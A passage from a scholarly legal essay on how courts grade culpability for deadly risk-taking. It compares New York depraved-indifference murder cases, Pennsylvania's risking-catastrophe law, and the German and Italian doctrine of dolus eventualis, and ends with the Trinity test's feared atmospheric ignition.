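Six years later, in *People v. Roe*, the court applied the *Register* test to a variation on Russian roulette (Hancock, 1989). Steven Roe, aged 15, was showing his weapons to two 13-year-olds at his home. He took out his father's shotgun and asked one of them, Darrin Seifert, to fetch five shells, three live and two dummies. He loaded four without regard to their order, pumped one into the chamber and pointed the gun at Darrin from about ten feet away. "Let's play Polish roulette," he said. "Who is first?" The gun fired and killed Darrin. Roe claimed that his foot had slipped and the gun had gone off by accident, but the trial judge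 convicted him of murder.

The risk was at least three times that of a single pull on a six-chamber revolver with one live round. If Roe picked from the five shells at random, the chance that the one in the chamber was live was 3/5, or 60 per cent. Judge Bellacosa, who dissented, understood the evidence to be that Roe had knowingly loaded two live shells and two dummies, which makes the chance 50 per cent. Hancock also called the odds even. But Roe, like Malone, may have thought it was safe to pull the trigger, since two police investigators testified that he had told them he believed he had chambered a dummy.

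Hancock compared the game to flipping a coin to decide whether somebody lives or dies. He thought the risk was plainly grave enough for murder, and he called the evidence of Roe's distress after the shooting "beside the point" because the grade did not depend on Roe's state of mind.

Bellacosa thought both the odds and Roe's distress afterward counted against a murder conviction. He would have reserved this kind of murder for risks close to certainty, where a reckless killing turns into a knowing one. After the shot, Roe dropped the gun, screamed at Darrin not to die, told the other boy to call an ambulance, and was pounding the wall with his fists when the police arrived. Bellacosa saw this as the opposite of hardness of heart. He thought it unfair that the trial judge had admitted Roe's gun magazines and posters partly as evidence of a depraved mind, while the majority disregarded his grief.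 (Hancock answered that Roe's interest in guns helped to prove he knew the danger.) Bellacosa feared that the law would put reckless teenagers in the same class as contract killers.

His first argument goes too far because it would exclude ordinary Russian roulette, and Hancock could cite several authorities for treating that as murder. The argument from Roe's grief is better but also limited. Grief shows that Roe did not want Darrin to die, but nobody had claimed that he did. People who gamble with someone else's life may well be horrified when that person dies, and their horror does not prove that they gave that life enough weight beforehand. Roe's grief is still some evidence of his attitude, but under the *Register* test a court could not use it to decide the grade of the offense.

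### From the risk to the person's attitude

Jasen's prediction came true. If the grade depends on how likely the victim was to die, deliberate killings meet the standard most easily, because a man who shoots someone repeatedly at close range creates a much higher risk of death than a roulette player does. Prosecutors began charging the same killing as both intentional and depraved-indifference murder, so that jurors who doubted the intent could still convict of murder. In *People v. Sanchez* (2002), the Court of Appeals upheld a depraved-indifference conviction for a point-blank shooting after an argument. Judges Smith and Rosenblatt objected in dissent that prosecutors could now bring the charge in any intentional killing.

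The court changed direction between 2003 and 2005, rejecting depraved-indifference convictions in a series of killings that looked intentional. In one, the defendant had shot his victim in the chest, then in the head, then eight more times as the victim lay on the floor. Someone who means to kill is not indifferent to whether his victim dies. In *People v. Suarez* (2005), the court said that a depraved killer acts because "one simply doesn't care whether grievous harm results or not." Smith pointed out in *Feingold* that not caring can only be a state of mind.

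The dissenters in *Feingold* accepted the description of depraved indifference from *Suarez* but thought Feingold's conduct met it. Judge Ciparick wrote that Feingold had turned his apartment into a bomb that needed only a spark, and that failing even to think about the neighbours could itself be depraved indifference. Chief Judge Kaye agreed, reasoning that a man so self-absorbed that he forgets everyone around him is as indifferent as a malicious one. She added that, on the majority's reasoning, Feingold could not have been guilty of depraved-indifference murder even if the explosion had killed hundreds.

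Kaye was right about this consequence, given what the trial judge found. But if Feingold never thought about his neighbours, as the dissenters describe him, it is hard to see how he was reckless about their safety and not just negligent. Kaye noted that Feingold had not contested the finding of recklessness. The majority's position is also difficult, because it must explain how a man can know that he is endangering a building full of people, go ahead, and still care about them.

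The best explanation is probably that awareness comes in degrees. Feingold may have known that gas explodes, and even thought briefly of the people next door, without keeping the danger in mind as he prepared to die. This would make him reckless, but less clearly indifferent than someone who considered the neighbours and decided they did not matter. The trial judge seems to have seen him roughly this way, though he did not say how much Feingold had understood.

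*Feingold* does not prevent courts from inferring a person's attitude from the danger he creates. Kaye gave the example of someone who derails a train to kill himself and kills passengers in the other cars. Smith agreed that this would be a classic depraved-indifference murder, because the circumstances would be compelling evidence that the person did not care. He also accepted that a different judge might reasonably have inferred depraved indifference from Feingold's own acts. If the trial judge had announced a guilty verdict without explaining it, the Court of Appeals could have upheld it.

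Feingold received the lower grade of offense partly because the judge was unusually candid. That seems arbitrary, but such results are common when one person has to decide what another was thinking. Kaye also feared that prosecutors would no longer be able to use the charge against people who endangered many others and claimed they had not meant to. The charge survived, however. In *People v Heidgen*, for example, Lippman (2013) affirmed three convictions for depraved-indifference murder.

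New York's standard jury instructions (New York Courts, 2012) follow *Feingold*, but the decision is binding only in New York. In 2005, New Mexico's Supreme Court cited both *Register* and *Neitzel* when it distinguished murder from lesser killings by the likelihood of death. It said that extreme recklessness differs from ordinary recklessness in degree, not in kind.

### Two theories of what makes recklessness worse

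Legal scholars have also disagreed about whether risk or attitude should matter more. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Kenneth Simons (2014) argues that modern criminal codes grade people too much by what they believe and too little by what they want or care about. In one of his examples, a man tortures someone for pleasure, knowing that he may kill his victim but planning to keep him alive so that he can continue. The victim dies. The torturer neither wanted the death nor thought it practically certain, so he would be guilty only of manslaughter if liability depended just on purpose and belief. Yet he seems at least as bad as many people who kill knowingly.

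The example also suggests that the wording in *Suarez* is too narrow. The torturer does care whether his victim dies, but only because a death would spoil his plan, not for the victim's sake.

Simons also denies that people are always more culpable when they know more about a risk. Suppose one manufacturer studies a product's dangers thoroughly and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh them, while another skips the research to sell sooner. Simons thinks the second is worse, although the first knows more. He adds that anyone who does something often enough can be nearly certain of causing harm eventually. A person who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can expect at least one faultless accident that damages someone's property, but he is not guilty of knowingly destroying property. Simons would treat such statistical knowledge as presumptively wrongful only in limited circumstances,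 such as when someone knowingly imposes a high, concentrated risk of serious harm on another person.

The main difficulty with grading by attitude is that a person's concern may not change what he does. Two men might each fill an apartment with gas, equally aware that the building may explode. One is sick with worry about the neighbours, and the other hardly thinks of them. Neither turns off the gas, so both put the neighbours in the same danger. Convicting the worried man of a lesser offence would give him credit for a feeling he did not act on.

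A court might look for signs of concern in the rest of the man's life, but then it risks judging his character instead of his crime. Simons acknowledges this risk and argues that a spotless record has no obvious bearing on the punishment a killer deserves, and that years of callousness do not show how culpable someone was at the time of the crime. On this view, Michael Jeffries's history of drunk driving should have counted mainly as evidence of what he knew about the danger.

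Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan's theory avoids much of this problem because it measures concern by what people choose to do. They hold that a person is culpable when he acts with insufficient concern for others. They judge his concern by comparing the risk he believed he was imposing with his reasons for imposing it. This makes purpose, knowledge and recklessness forms of the same fault.

The surgeon from the Colorado decision shows no lack of concern, because her reason justifies the high risk she takes. A roulette player who believes the risk is one in six shows very little concern, because he wants only a thrill. Someone who takes the same risk for a better reason that still does not justify it falls somewhere between them. *Register* had no such middle position, because the size of an unjustifiable risk decided the grade, whether the reason for taking it was nearly good enough or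 worthless.

Under the theory, Feingold's culpability depends on how likely he thought an explosion was, which the New York judges barely discussed. His wish to die could not justify endangering the whole building. He was highly culpable if he believed there was a serious chance of killing several neighbours, even if he bore them no ill will, but much less so if he assumed that the gas would stay behind the taped door and poison only him.

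But if culpability depends on the risk a person believes he is taking, he seems to benefit from not thinking about it. Simons's hurried manufacturer may have a low estimate of the danger because it did no research. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that anyone who suspects a danger and declines to look is already consciously taking a risk. That reply covers deliberate avoidance, but not someone so selfish that the danger to others never occurs to him. He would not be culpable at all on their measure, whereas Kaye thought such a person showed the essence of depraved indifference.

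### Why a harmless pull of the trigger is not attempted murder

If culpability depends on what a person believed and why he acted, luck should not affect it, and a Russian roulette player whose gun does not fire is as culpable as one whose gun does. Cahill, in *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and the Design of Criminal Law*, lists Alexander and Ferzan among the scholars who would abolish the distinction between attempts and completed crimes. Another, Sanford Kadish, used Russian roulette to argue that liability should not depend on whether the chamber happened to be loaded.

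Under American law, there is no murder if nobody dies, and in nearly every state there is no attempted murder either unless the Russian roulette player meant to kill. The usual reason is that an attempt requires trying to bring about the result, and a player who hopes the gun will not fire is not trying to cause a death. The Model Penal Code's commentary accepts recklessness about the circumstances of an attempted crime, but not about a result such as a death. Utah's highest court rejected the offence of attempted depraved-indifference homicide in 1992, and courts in many other states have rejected attempted reckless manslaughter. Colorado, however, recognises both offences, and Florida allows convictions for attempted second-degree murder without proof of an intent to kill.

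Some scholars give practical reasons for the usual rule. Joshua Dressler argues that reckless conduct is weaker evidence of future dangerousness than an attempt to kill. Andrew Ashworth, who sees little moral difference between reckless acts that kill and those that don't, warns that punishing reckless attempts would extend the criminal law considerably and give the police more power. Alan Michaels similarly argues that any dangerous act might become attempted manslaughter. For example, a drunk driver who got home without hurting anyone could face a homicide charge.

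Cahill finds the conceptual arguments mostly unpersuasive, and thinks that some of them, taken seriously, would count against having any general law of attempts. He seems right that the meaning of "attempt" cannot settle the matter, because a legislature could give the offence another name. Most have done so, and as he notes, reckless endangerment and similar offences already cover nearly the same conduct. The practical objections are better understood as reasons to keep the penalties for these offences well below those for murder.

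New York's penalties differed greatly depending on whether anyone died. Bellacosa noted in *Roe* that murder carried a minimum sentence of fifteen years to life. Feingold received probation even while his conviction was for the first-degree offence, which required the same recklessness and depraved indifference as murder. If a neighbour had died and Feingold had been convicted of murder, the judge would have had to send him to prison for at least fifteen years.

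### Risking a catastrophe: the Philadelphia pier

Reckless endangerment does not distinguish between risks to one person and risks to many. New York's first-degree offence requires a grave risk of death to "another person", so someone who endangers a roommate and someone who endangers a whole building commit the same crime. Prosecutors can bring a separate count for each person at risk. Section 220.2 of the Model Penal Code addresses large-scale risks through the offence of risking a catastrophe, and Pennsylvania has its own version.

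Castille (2005), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny*, sets out Pennsylvania's catastrophe statute. The statute applies to explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, the release of poison gas, radioactive material or another harmful or destructive force or substance, and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Causing a catastrophe by any of these means is a first-degree felony if done intentionally or knowingly, and a second-degree felony if done recklessly. Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe in the "employment" of such means is a third-degree felony, even if no catastrophe follows.

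Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny ran a nightclub and a banquet hall on Pier 34 in the Delaware River. Part of the pier collapsed in 1994. According to the prosecution's evidence, engineers advised the men in 1995 to rebuild it completely, but they chose a cheaper repair and soon stopped paying for anyone to monitor it. In 1999 an engineer told them that the pier had moved about an inch and a half and again urged them to have it monitored. Asbell replied that monitoring would tell him nothing he did not already know.

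On 18 May 2000 the cracks were suddenly much wider. Jess Tyson, a marine construction expert, estimated that the pier had moved about eight inches in two days. He told the men that it would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening, as the tide went out, and if not then, by the next morning's tide. Karetny was dismayed because he had a bar mitzvah booked. He told employees to cover the openings with steel plates and a rug and put large flowerpots on top. The nightclub opened as usual. At about eight o'clock the pier collapsed with forty or fifty people in the club, killing three women and injuring forty-three others, including some rescuers.

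Prosecutors charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment, risking a catastrophe, failing to prevent one, and conspiracy. Soteropoulos (2005), in *Felonies restored in pier collapse*, reported that the catastrophe and conspiracy felonies could bring up to fourteen years in prison. The trial court dismissed those two felony charges before trial, and an intermediate appeal court agreed. Both courts reasoned that the men had not used any dangerous means and had only failed to stop an old pier from collapsing, which was at most the misdemeanour of failing to prevent a catastrophe.

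Castille, writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, reinstated the two felony charges. He accepted that ignoring the danger might not by itself count as employing a dangerous means. But the men had also advertised the club, kept it open and hidden the cracks from their customers, and a jury could find that these acts did count. He rejected the argument that the means must be inherently dangerous. An earlier defendant, for example, had started a catastrophic fire by dropping a cigarette. The court decided only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial, not that Asbell and Karetny were guilty.

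The court had already held that risk is enough for this offence. In the case summarised in ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the defendants discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. They were guilty even though the government had contained much of the pollution, because containing it did not undo the risk the defendants had created.

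Prosecutors also do not have to prove extreme indifference. Someone who filled a Pennsylvania apartment block with gas, as Feingold did in Manhattan, could probably face a felony charge for risking a catastrophe even if a judge believed that he cared about his neighbours. The offence is graded much lower than murder. Asbell and Karetny were not charged with murder, although three people had died and their own expert had told them that a collapse was far more likely than the gun firing in Russian roulette.

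## The Turin steelworks fire and the Berlin street race: what it means to accept a death

After a fire killed seven steelworkers in Turin in 2007, Italian prosecutors went further than those in the Philadelphia pier case and charged the company's chief executive with intentional homicide. Because Italian law recognises dolus eventualis, the lowest form of intent, they could do this without claiming that he wanted anyone to die.

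Italian and German law have no general category of recklessness between intent and negligence, so a person who knowingly takes a risk and kills someone must be judged to have acted either intentionally or negligently. If he accepted the death, he killed intentionally. He is guilty only of conscious negligence, which carries a much lighter penalty, if he foresaw the death but trusted that it would not happen. Some of what American lawyers call recklessness therefore counts as intent, and the rest as negligence.

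The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, restated its two-part definition of dolus eventualis in BGH (2018). The person must recognise death as a possible, not entirely remote, result of his act. He must also approve of it, or at least reconcile himself to it for the sake of his goal, even if he is indifferent to it or would rather it did not happen. He is consciously negligent if he does not agree to the result and trusts, seriously and not just vaguely, that it will not happen.

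A knife-thrower is a standard example of conscious negligence in *Cassazione Penale, Sezioni Unite, 18 settembre 2014 n. 38343* (Corte di Cassazione, 2014), the judgment of Italy's highest court on the Turin fire. He knows a knife could kill his assistant but trusts his aim. Courts find it much harder to classify people who have less reason for their confidence, or who never decide how confident they are.

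### The fire on line 5

ThyssenKrupp's Italian steel company had decided to close its Turin plant and move the machinery to Terni, but it kept the plant running while maintenance declined and many of the most experienced workers left. Oil and oil-soaked paper collected on the floor around line 5, where workers heat-treated rolled steel and cleaned it in acid. Small fires broke out almost daily, and the workers put them out by hand.

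Management had received several warnings. In June 2006 a fire destroyed another of the group's plants, and the group then made fire prevention an absolute priority and provided extra funding, including several million euros for the Italian company. The insurer's engineers recommended an automatic system to detect and extinguish fires on line 5. Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive, who was personally responsible for workplace safety, postponed the spending to a later financial year, and then until after the line had moved to Terni.

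The fire broke out on the night of 5–6 December 2007 (Aimi 2017, *Si conclude definitivamente il processo ThyssenKrupp*). A steel strip rubbed against the side of the line for several minutes, and the sparks lit the paper and oil below. Workers ran towards the flames with short-range extinguishers and tried a fire hose, but no water came out. The heat burst a rubber pipe full of high-pressure hydraulic oil, which sprayed into the air and exploded in a cloud of flame that spread twelve metres and engulfed the men. Inspectors later found 116 safety irregularities at the plant.

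### Why two Turin courts disagreed about Espenhahn

The trial court convicted Espenhahn of intentional homicide. It found that he knew how far the plant had deteriorated, understood the danger of a sudden oil fire and expected the company to save money by keeping the line running until the best moment to move it. The judges accepted that he hoped nothing would happen, but they held that hope reduces the crime to conscious negligence only if it is reasonable, and they found no reasonable basis for his. He said he had relied on his staff's skill and on a fire-protection system in the pump room. But that system did not cover the pipes along the line, and the local managers had neither the training nor the authority to deal with the danger.

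The court convicted five other managers of negligent homicide. It thought their hope was more reasonable, because they had relied on Espenhahn's experience.

On 28 February 2013 the appeal court reduced Espenhahn's offence to negligent homicide, aggravated because he had foreseen the result. The court asked whether he would still have acted if he had been certain that the fire would happen. Under this acceptance test, which Italian lawyers call Frank's formula after the German jurist Reinhard Frank, a person accepted the harm if the answer is yes.

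The appeal judges concluded that Espenhahn had not accepted the deaths. He wanted to save money, and a disastrous fire would have defeated that purpose by destroying machinery, stopping production, damaging the company's reputation and forcing it to pay compensation for the deaths. The judges thought an experienced businessman would not have been irrational enough to accept that outcome. They believed he and the other managers had expected the workers to go on putting out small fires as they always had. The judges wrote that this confidence was enormously imprudent, but that such imprudence amounts to negligence.

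The judges' comparison is weaker than it looks because it shows only that a disaster would have been a bad bargain if it were certain to happen. Espenhahn was choosing whether to risk one, and businesses often take a small chance of a large loss to save money. The judges also said their conclusion held even if they ignored the moral significance of the deaths and counted only the damage to the company. By that reasoning, an executive who cared nothing for his workers would pass the test as long as fires were expensive. So would Simons's torturer, who wants his victim alive only so that he can keep hurting him.

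The prosecutor objected that the court had judged Espenhahn on what he might have done instead of what he did. To prove dolus eventualis, the lowest form of intent, the prosecution now had to show that he would have acted with a higher one. Hardly any employer would exchange a worker's life for a known saving, so the test would in practice rule out dolus eventualis in workplace deaths. The prosecutor argued that a person accepts a risk if he neither resolves his doubts nor has good reason to be confident, and that Espenhahn had only hoped for luck.

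The acceptance test did not make the outcome predictable either. According to *Dolo eventuale (quadro sinottico)*, an Italian teaching outline, both Turin courts referred to Frank's formula but reached opposite results.

### Why accepting a risk was not enough

The Corte di Cassazione's joint chambers, which settle disputed points of law, decided the case on 24 April 2014 and upheld the finding of negligence. They rejected the prosecutor's view that accepting a risk is the same as accepting the harm. Knowing about a danger and managing it carelessly is a typical form of negligence. If accepting a risk were enough for intent, every driver who knowingly ran a red light in traffic and killed someone would be guilty of intentional homicide.

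For dolus eventualis, the court required a psychological attitude close enough to will. The person must clearly see the harm as a real prospect and decide to act even if that means causing it. Earlier decisions had described the person as weighing his goal against someone else's life or safety, putting his goal first and accepting the harm as a price he may have to pay for it.

The joint chambers also rejected the theory that conscious negligence always involves foreseeing a harm and then concluding that it will not happen. The theory fits the knife-thrower, but Italian law punishes negligence more heavily when the person acts despite foreseeing the harm, which implies that he still foresees it when he acts. Many careless people never resolve their doubts and carry on out of thoughtlessness, incompetence or poor judgement. The court held that an unresolved doubt is not by itself acceptance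 of the harm.

Under this ruling, the Italian approach differs from the BGH's wording, which says a negligent person seriously trusts that all will be well. An executive who avoids thinking about a danger may lack that trust, but an Italian court could still find him negligent because nothing shows that he had decided to put up with a death.

The court was cautious about Frank's formula, citing the common criticisms that it is hypothetical and invites judges to assess the defendant's personality instead of what he was thinking. But the formula has the advantage of linking the defendant to the harm itself without making everything depend on his mood. The court treated it as one indicator among several, such as how likely the harm was, how long the conduct lasted and how the harm would have affected the defendant. It could be nearly decisive when judges could reliably answer its hypothetical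 question. If a reasonable doubt remained, they had to choose negligence.

The lawful setting mattered in this reasoning because it made mismanagement a likely explanation. The judges observed that defendants in cases of intentional crime had traditionally been people who pull out a gun and shoot an opponent, and that courts had only recently begun to apply the idea of intent to business, road traffic and sexual relationships. They advised particular caution, so that judges would not treat negligence as intent. The usefulness of steelmaking played little part, and no court suggested that the plant's output, or the money saved, justified leaving line 5 without proper fire protection.

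The managers still faced serious liability. The courts also convicted them of a separate offence, failing to install equipment to prevent accidents. The company had to pay a fine of €1 million and forfeit another €800,000. The joint chambers annulled part of the appeal judgment and sent the case back, and Aimi reports that a further ruling on 13 May 2016 closed it.

### The race down the Kurfürstendamm

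Courts have most often tested the idea of acceptance in cases of road deaths. In one Italian case, a man in a stolen two-tonne van fled from police through a city centre at more than 100 km/h, ran a series of red lights and caused a fatal collision. An appeal court ruled that he had only been negligent. The Corte di Cassazione rejected that ruling, even though a crash would have ended his escape as surely as the fire ended Espenhahn's savings. People who pursue a goal single-mindedly sometimes risk the very thing that would defeat it, so the appeal judges in Turin were too quick to treat that as unthinkable.

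German courts faced the same problem. At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two drivers, whom the judgments call H. and N., stopped beside each other at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm. After two short sprints they began a longer race, which the judges at the second trial put at about 1.6 kilometres. N. had the more powerful car and took the lead.

As they came out of a bend, both saw a red light about 250 metres ahead. Buildings hid the side street on the right. H. could still have braked, but he accelerated as hard as he could and entered the junction at 160 to 170 km/h, where the limit was 50. He hit a car that was crossing on a green light and killed its driver. N.'s passenger suffered serious injuries.

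In February 2017 a Berlin court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. In Germany an intentional killing is murder only if it has an aggravating feature, such as treachery, base motives or the use of means that endanger the public.

The BGH overturned both convictions on 1 March 2018, partly because of timing. The trial judges had found that the men accepted a death "at the latest now", when they entered the junction. By then neither could have avoided the crash. Someone who accepts a death only after he can no longer prevent it has not killed intentionally, because the intent must accompany an act or omission that causes the death.

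A different chamber of the same Berlin court heard the case again and, in March 2019, reached the same verdicts and sentences. This time it found that H. had accepted that someone might die while he could still brake, before he reached the junction. In BGH (2020), the judges upheld H.'s murder conviction but overturned N.'s and ordered a new trial for N. His car had not hit the victim, so he could share responsibility for the death only if the two men had formed a joint plan that included killing someone. A plan to race was not enough, and they hardly had time to form a new plan in the last few seconds.

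H. wanted to win, and a crash would have prevented that. The BGH noted that the trial court had not discussed this point, but saw no legal error. H. was behind in a slower car and knew he could win only by taking the greatest possible risk. The trial court was entitled to conclude that he wanted to win so badly that he ultimately did not care about the other consequences.

German judges do not always draw this conclusion from extreme danger. Dova (2015) describes a long-settled tendency at the BGH to limit intent to kill by requiring proof of will. In H.'s case, however, the evidence of will consisted largely of the danger itself. He challenged his conviction in the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), which held that it did not violate the constitutional requirement that criminal laws be certain. The criminal courts could start from the exceptional danger of the race and infer from all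 the circumstances that he had both foreseen and accepted a death.

### When a driver's danger to himself counts in his favour

The BGH held in 2018 that the risk of a driver dying in his own crash does not rule out intent to kill, but can be evidence against it. If a driver isn't trying to hurt anyone and knows that he could be badly hurt himself, his decision to go ahead suggests that he trusted there would be no crash. The strength of this evidence depends on how much danger he saw to himself. A motorcyclist has more to fear from a collision than someone in a car, and a car driver has more to fear from a lorry than from a pedestrian.

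The judges at the first trial had dismissed this evidence, reasoning that drivers of powerful sports cars feel as safe as if they were in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that no such general rule about drivers exists and that nothing showed these two had felt that way. The trial judges had also contradicted themselves by finding that both men felt perfectly safe but accepted the possible death of the passenger beside N.

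At the second trial the judges found that H. had foreseen that the front of his modern car might hit the weaker side of a crossing car. He thought such a crash could kill the people in the other car but would only slightly injure him. He never wore a seat belt, even though he drove riskily and had crashed before, and the court took this as a sign of how safe he felt in his car.

H. might have feared other crashes more, such as one with a lorry, but the BGH held that these did not matter. A driver can accept one kind of accident while trusting that a worse one won't happen, so a court should look at the accident that he foresaw and that then happened, and consider how dangerous he thought it would be for him. H. had foreseen almost exactly the crash that occurred and expected to survive it, so the risk to himself gave him little reason to trust that it would not happen.

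H. also could not rely on confidence in his own driving. He greatly overestimated his skill and told a psychologist that he could always stop or swerve in time. But he could not see into the side street, and he knew that by the time a car appeared it would be too late to react. From then on, as in Russian roulette, the outcome depended on whether somebody was in the way.

The BGH was stricter about how many deaths the driver had accepted. It rejected the finding that he had killed by means dangerous to the public, because the trial court had not shown that he foresaw and accepted harm beyond the first collision. It upheld the murder conviction on the grounds of treachery and base motives. So a person may accept one death without accepting many, even if the same act could cause both.

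### Michaels's argument for a missing mental state

Alan Michaels wanted American law to recognise something similar. In his 1998 article *Acceptance: The Missing Mental State*, he argued that the Model Penal Code lacks a category between recklessness and knowledge. By his definition, a person accepts a harm if they are reckless about it and would have acted the same way had they been certain it would follow. Michaels held that such a person is as culpable as someone who causes the harm knowingly.

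The hunter who fires through a bystander to hit a bird shows why. Suppose a second hunter thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a bystander is in the way, but would fire even if he were sure. Under the Code, the first hunter acts knowingly and the second recklessly. Yet both are willing to kill a person for a bird, and they differ only in how certain they are that someone is in the way. Michaels's category would include both. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* challenges the Code's ranking more broadly, by questioning the assumption that intentional harm always deserves greater liability than conduct that foreseeably risks the same harm.

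Under the acceptance test, a Russian roulette player usually has not accepted the death, even though he is the standard example of extreme indifference. James Malone would almost certainly not have pulled the trigger had he known that the gun would fire and kill his friend. Most players would refuse too, if only because the game requires uncertainty. Acceptance may be a good reason to treat some killers as murderers, but it cannot explain why the roulette player is one.

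Simple arithmetic shows why his conduct can still be so grave. Let *B* be the value he places on his gain from the act, *V* the weight he gives to the victim's life, and *p* the chance of death as he sees it. If he acts only when he thinks the gain outweighs the risk, he acts when *B* > *pV*, so if he acts, *V* must be less than *B*/*p*. Under the acceptance test, *p* is set at 1 and the question is whether *V* is less than *B*.

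Someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's life at odds of one in six shows that he values that life at less than six times the thrill of the game. He might refuse to kill for one thrill, but it is still contemptible to value a life so little. At odds of one in a thousand, the same choice shows only that he values the life at less than a thousand times his gain. Low odds therefore reveal much less about a person's attitude unless his purpose is trivial. Nobody makes such calculations during a game, but the odds and the purpose together can reveal indifference even in someone who would have stopped had he been certain of a death.

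The roulette player would probably meet the BGH's definition more easily than Michaels's. He recognises that someone could die, goes ahead for the thrill, and has no skill or safeguard that could justify seriously trusting that no one will. A German court could find that he reconciled himself to the death even though he would not have pulled the trigger had it been certain.

Espenhahn passes the acceptance test more easily because, as the appeal court found, a fire would have ruined the plan he was trying to carry out. This result depends little on whether he cared about the workers. The test also doesn't measure how much danger he was willing to impose on them for a modest saving, which an American jury would have to consider in deciding whether his recklessness was extreme.

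Someone who would die in the harm he risks almost automatically passes the test of whether certainty of the harm would have stopped him. Let *S* be the weight he gives to his own life, so that he acts only if *B* > *p*(*V* + *S*). If he were certain of the harm, *S* alone would usually be enough to stop him, even if *V* were zero. The exceptions are people who want to die, as Larry Feingold did, or who value their goal above their own lives. Exposing himself to the danger is still evidence of what he believed, because if he values his life highly, he must have thought *p* very small or his goal very important. It is little evidence of how much he cared for the other people he put at risk.

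Under the BGH's rule, a driver's danger to himself counts as evidence that he trusted the crash would not happen, but it carries little weight if he expects to avoid serious injury. H. expected only slight injuries from the crash he foresaw, so *S* played no part in his calculation, however highly he valued his own life.

### Optimists and hypothetical choices

Critics object that any test based on acceptance rewards people who deceive themselves. In a 2001 case, the Corte di Cassazione upheld a finding of conscious negligence against a man who had infected his wife with HIV through repeated unprotected sex without telling her he had the virus. He had little education and still felt well, and the appeal judges thought he had convinced himself that she would not be harmed. The court held that such a belief excludes intent, whether or not it is correct. In a later case, the court upheld a conviction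 for intentional injury against a woman who had infected her partner over many years. Her husband had died of AIDS, so she could hardly have misunderstood the danger.

Any system that judges people by what they believed would excuse the man, and the Model Penal Code does the same with someone who is honestly unaware of a risk. An optimist who knows he has no grounds for his confidence but finds it convenient is more troubling. The trial court in Turin tried to deal with him by requiring hope to be reasonable. That is a sensible test of how carefully someone behaved, but an unreasonable hope may still be sincere, and sincere hope is evidence that the person had not accepted the harm.

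The acceptance test is less generous to optimists than critics suggest, because it depends on what the person would have done had he been certain of the harm. If a manager believed his plant was safe but would have carried on even knowing that workers would die, his optimism does not help him, as long as he was aware of a real risk. The test does help a manager who would have stopped, however foolishly he assessed the danger and however great it was. That is hard to defend if he was willing to impose a 90 per cent chance of death but not a certainty.

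The other main objection is that the defendant never faced the choice the test describes. He can say that he would have stopped, and after a death he will probably mean it. Judges must then guess from his character, and may punish him for a decision he never made. A supporter of the test can answer that the hypothetical choice only helps judges discover what the defendant cared about when he acted. That answer is fair in clear cases, such as a hunter who says beforehand that he will shoot whoever is in the way, but it helps less with people who have never considered what they would sacrifice.

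Courts have stronger evidence when they look at what a person did to prevent the harm. In Italy, a man drove an SUV the wrong way along a motorway at very high speed for about ten minutes and killed four people. The Corte di Cassazione upheld a pre-trial ruling that treated the deaths as intentional, chiefly because none of his manoeuvres suggested he was trying to avoid other cars. A court can weigh such evidence without imagining a different choice. The same kind of evidence would have counted against Espenhahn because he had postponed the fire protection, but the workers' success in putting out the daily fires gave him an explanation the SUV driver lacked.

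## The Trinity test (1945): going ahead on a calculated tiny chance

On 16 July 1945, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, some physicists on the project had wondered whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Unlike James Malone or the drivers on the Kurfürstendamm, they tried to estimate the danger before going ahead.

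### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, such as those of uranium. It also creates temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, at which light nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse and release energy too. The fear was that nitrogen in the air would fuse, and that the heat might then set off the hydrogen in the oceans (Science Musings, 1992). Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's designers, took the idea seriously enough to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project.

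Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was much less worried. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said it "never occurred" to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire. He believed the physicists already knew by then that this was impossible. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the test would wipe out all life. James Conant, one of the project's leading administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the white light seemed to fill the sky and last for seconds.

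Teller had worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski during the war. The fullest account of their reasoning is report LA-602, which they completed with Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime argument exactly.

A fire spreads through a pile of wood because each burning piece gives off enough heat to light the next. Similarly, a nuclear reaction could spread through the air only if fusion released energy faster than the heated air lost it. The energy would come mainly from pairs of nitrogen nuclei reacting, and would be lost mainly as radiation from hot electrons. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it would escape without heating the air nearby. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater.

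Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such energies, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. The air still lost more energy than the reactions produced, although the margin shrank at the highest temperatures. Their figures also imply that heating a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to those temperatures would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, while the Trinity bomb contained a few kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the escaping light would collide with electrons and carry away even more of their energy, through an effect that Compton had discovered.

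"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" a nuclear reaction to spread through the air. But it left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. So Trinity was almost certainly never a danger to the whole planet. But the people who set it off had less evidence for this, and criminal law would judge them by what they believed at the time.

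### Where Compton's "three in a million" comes from

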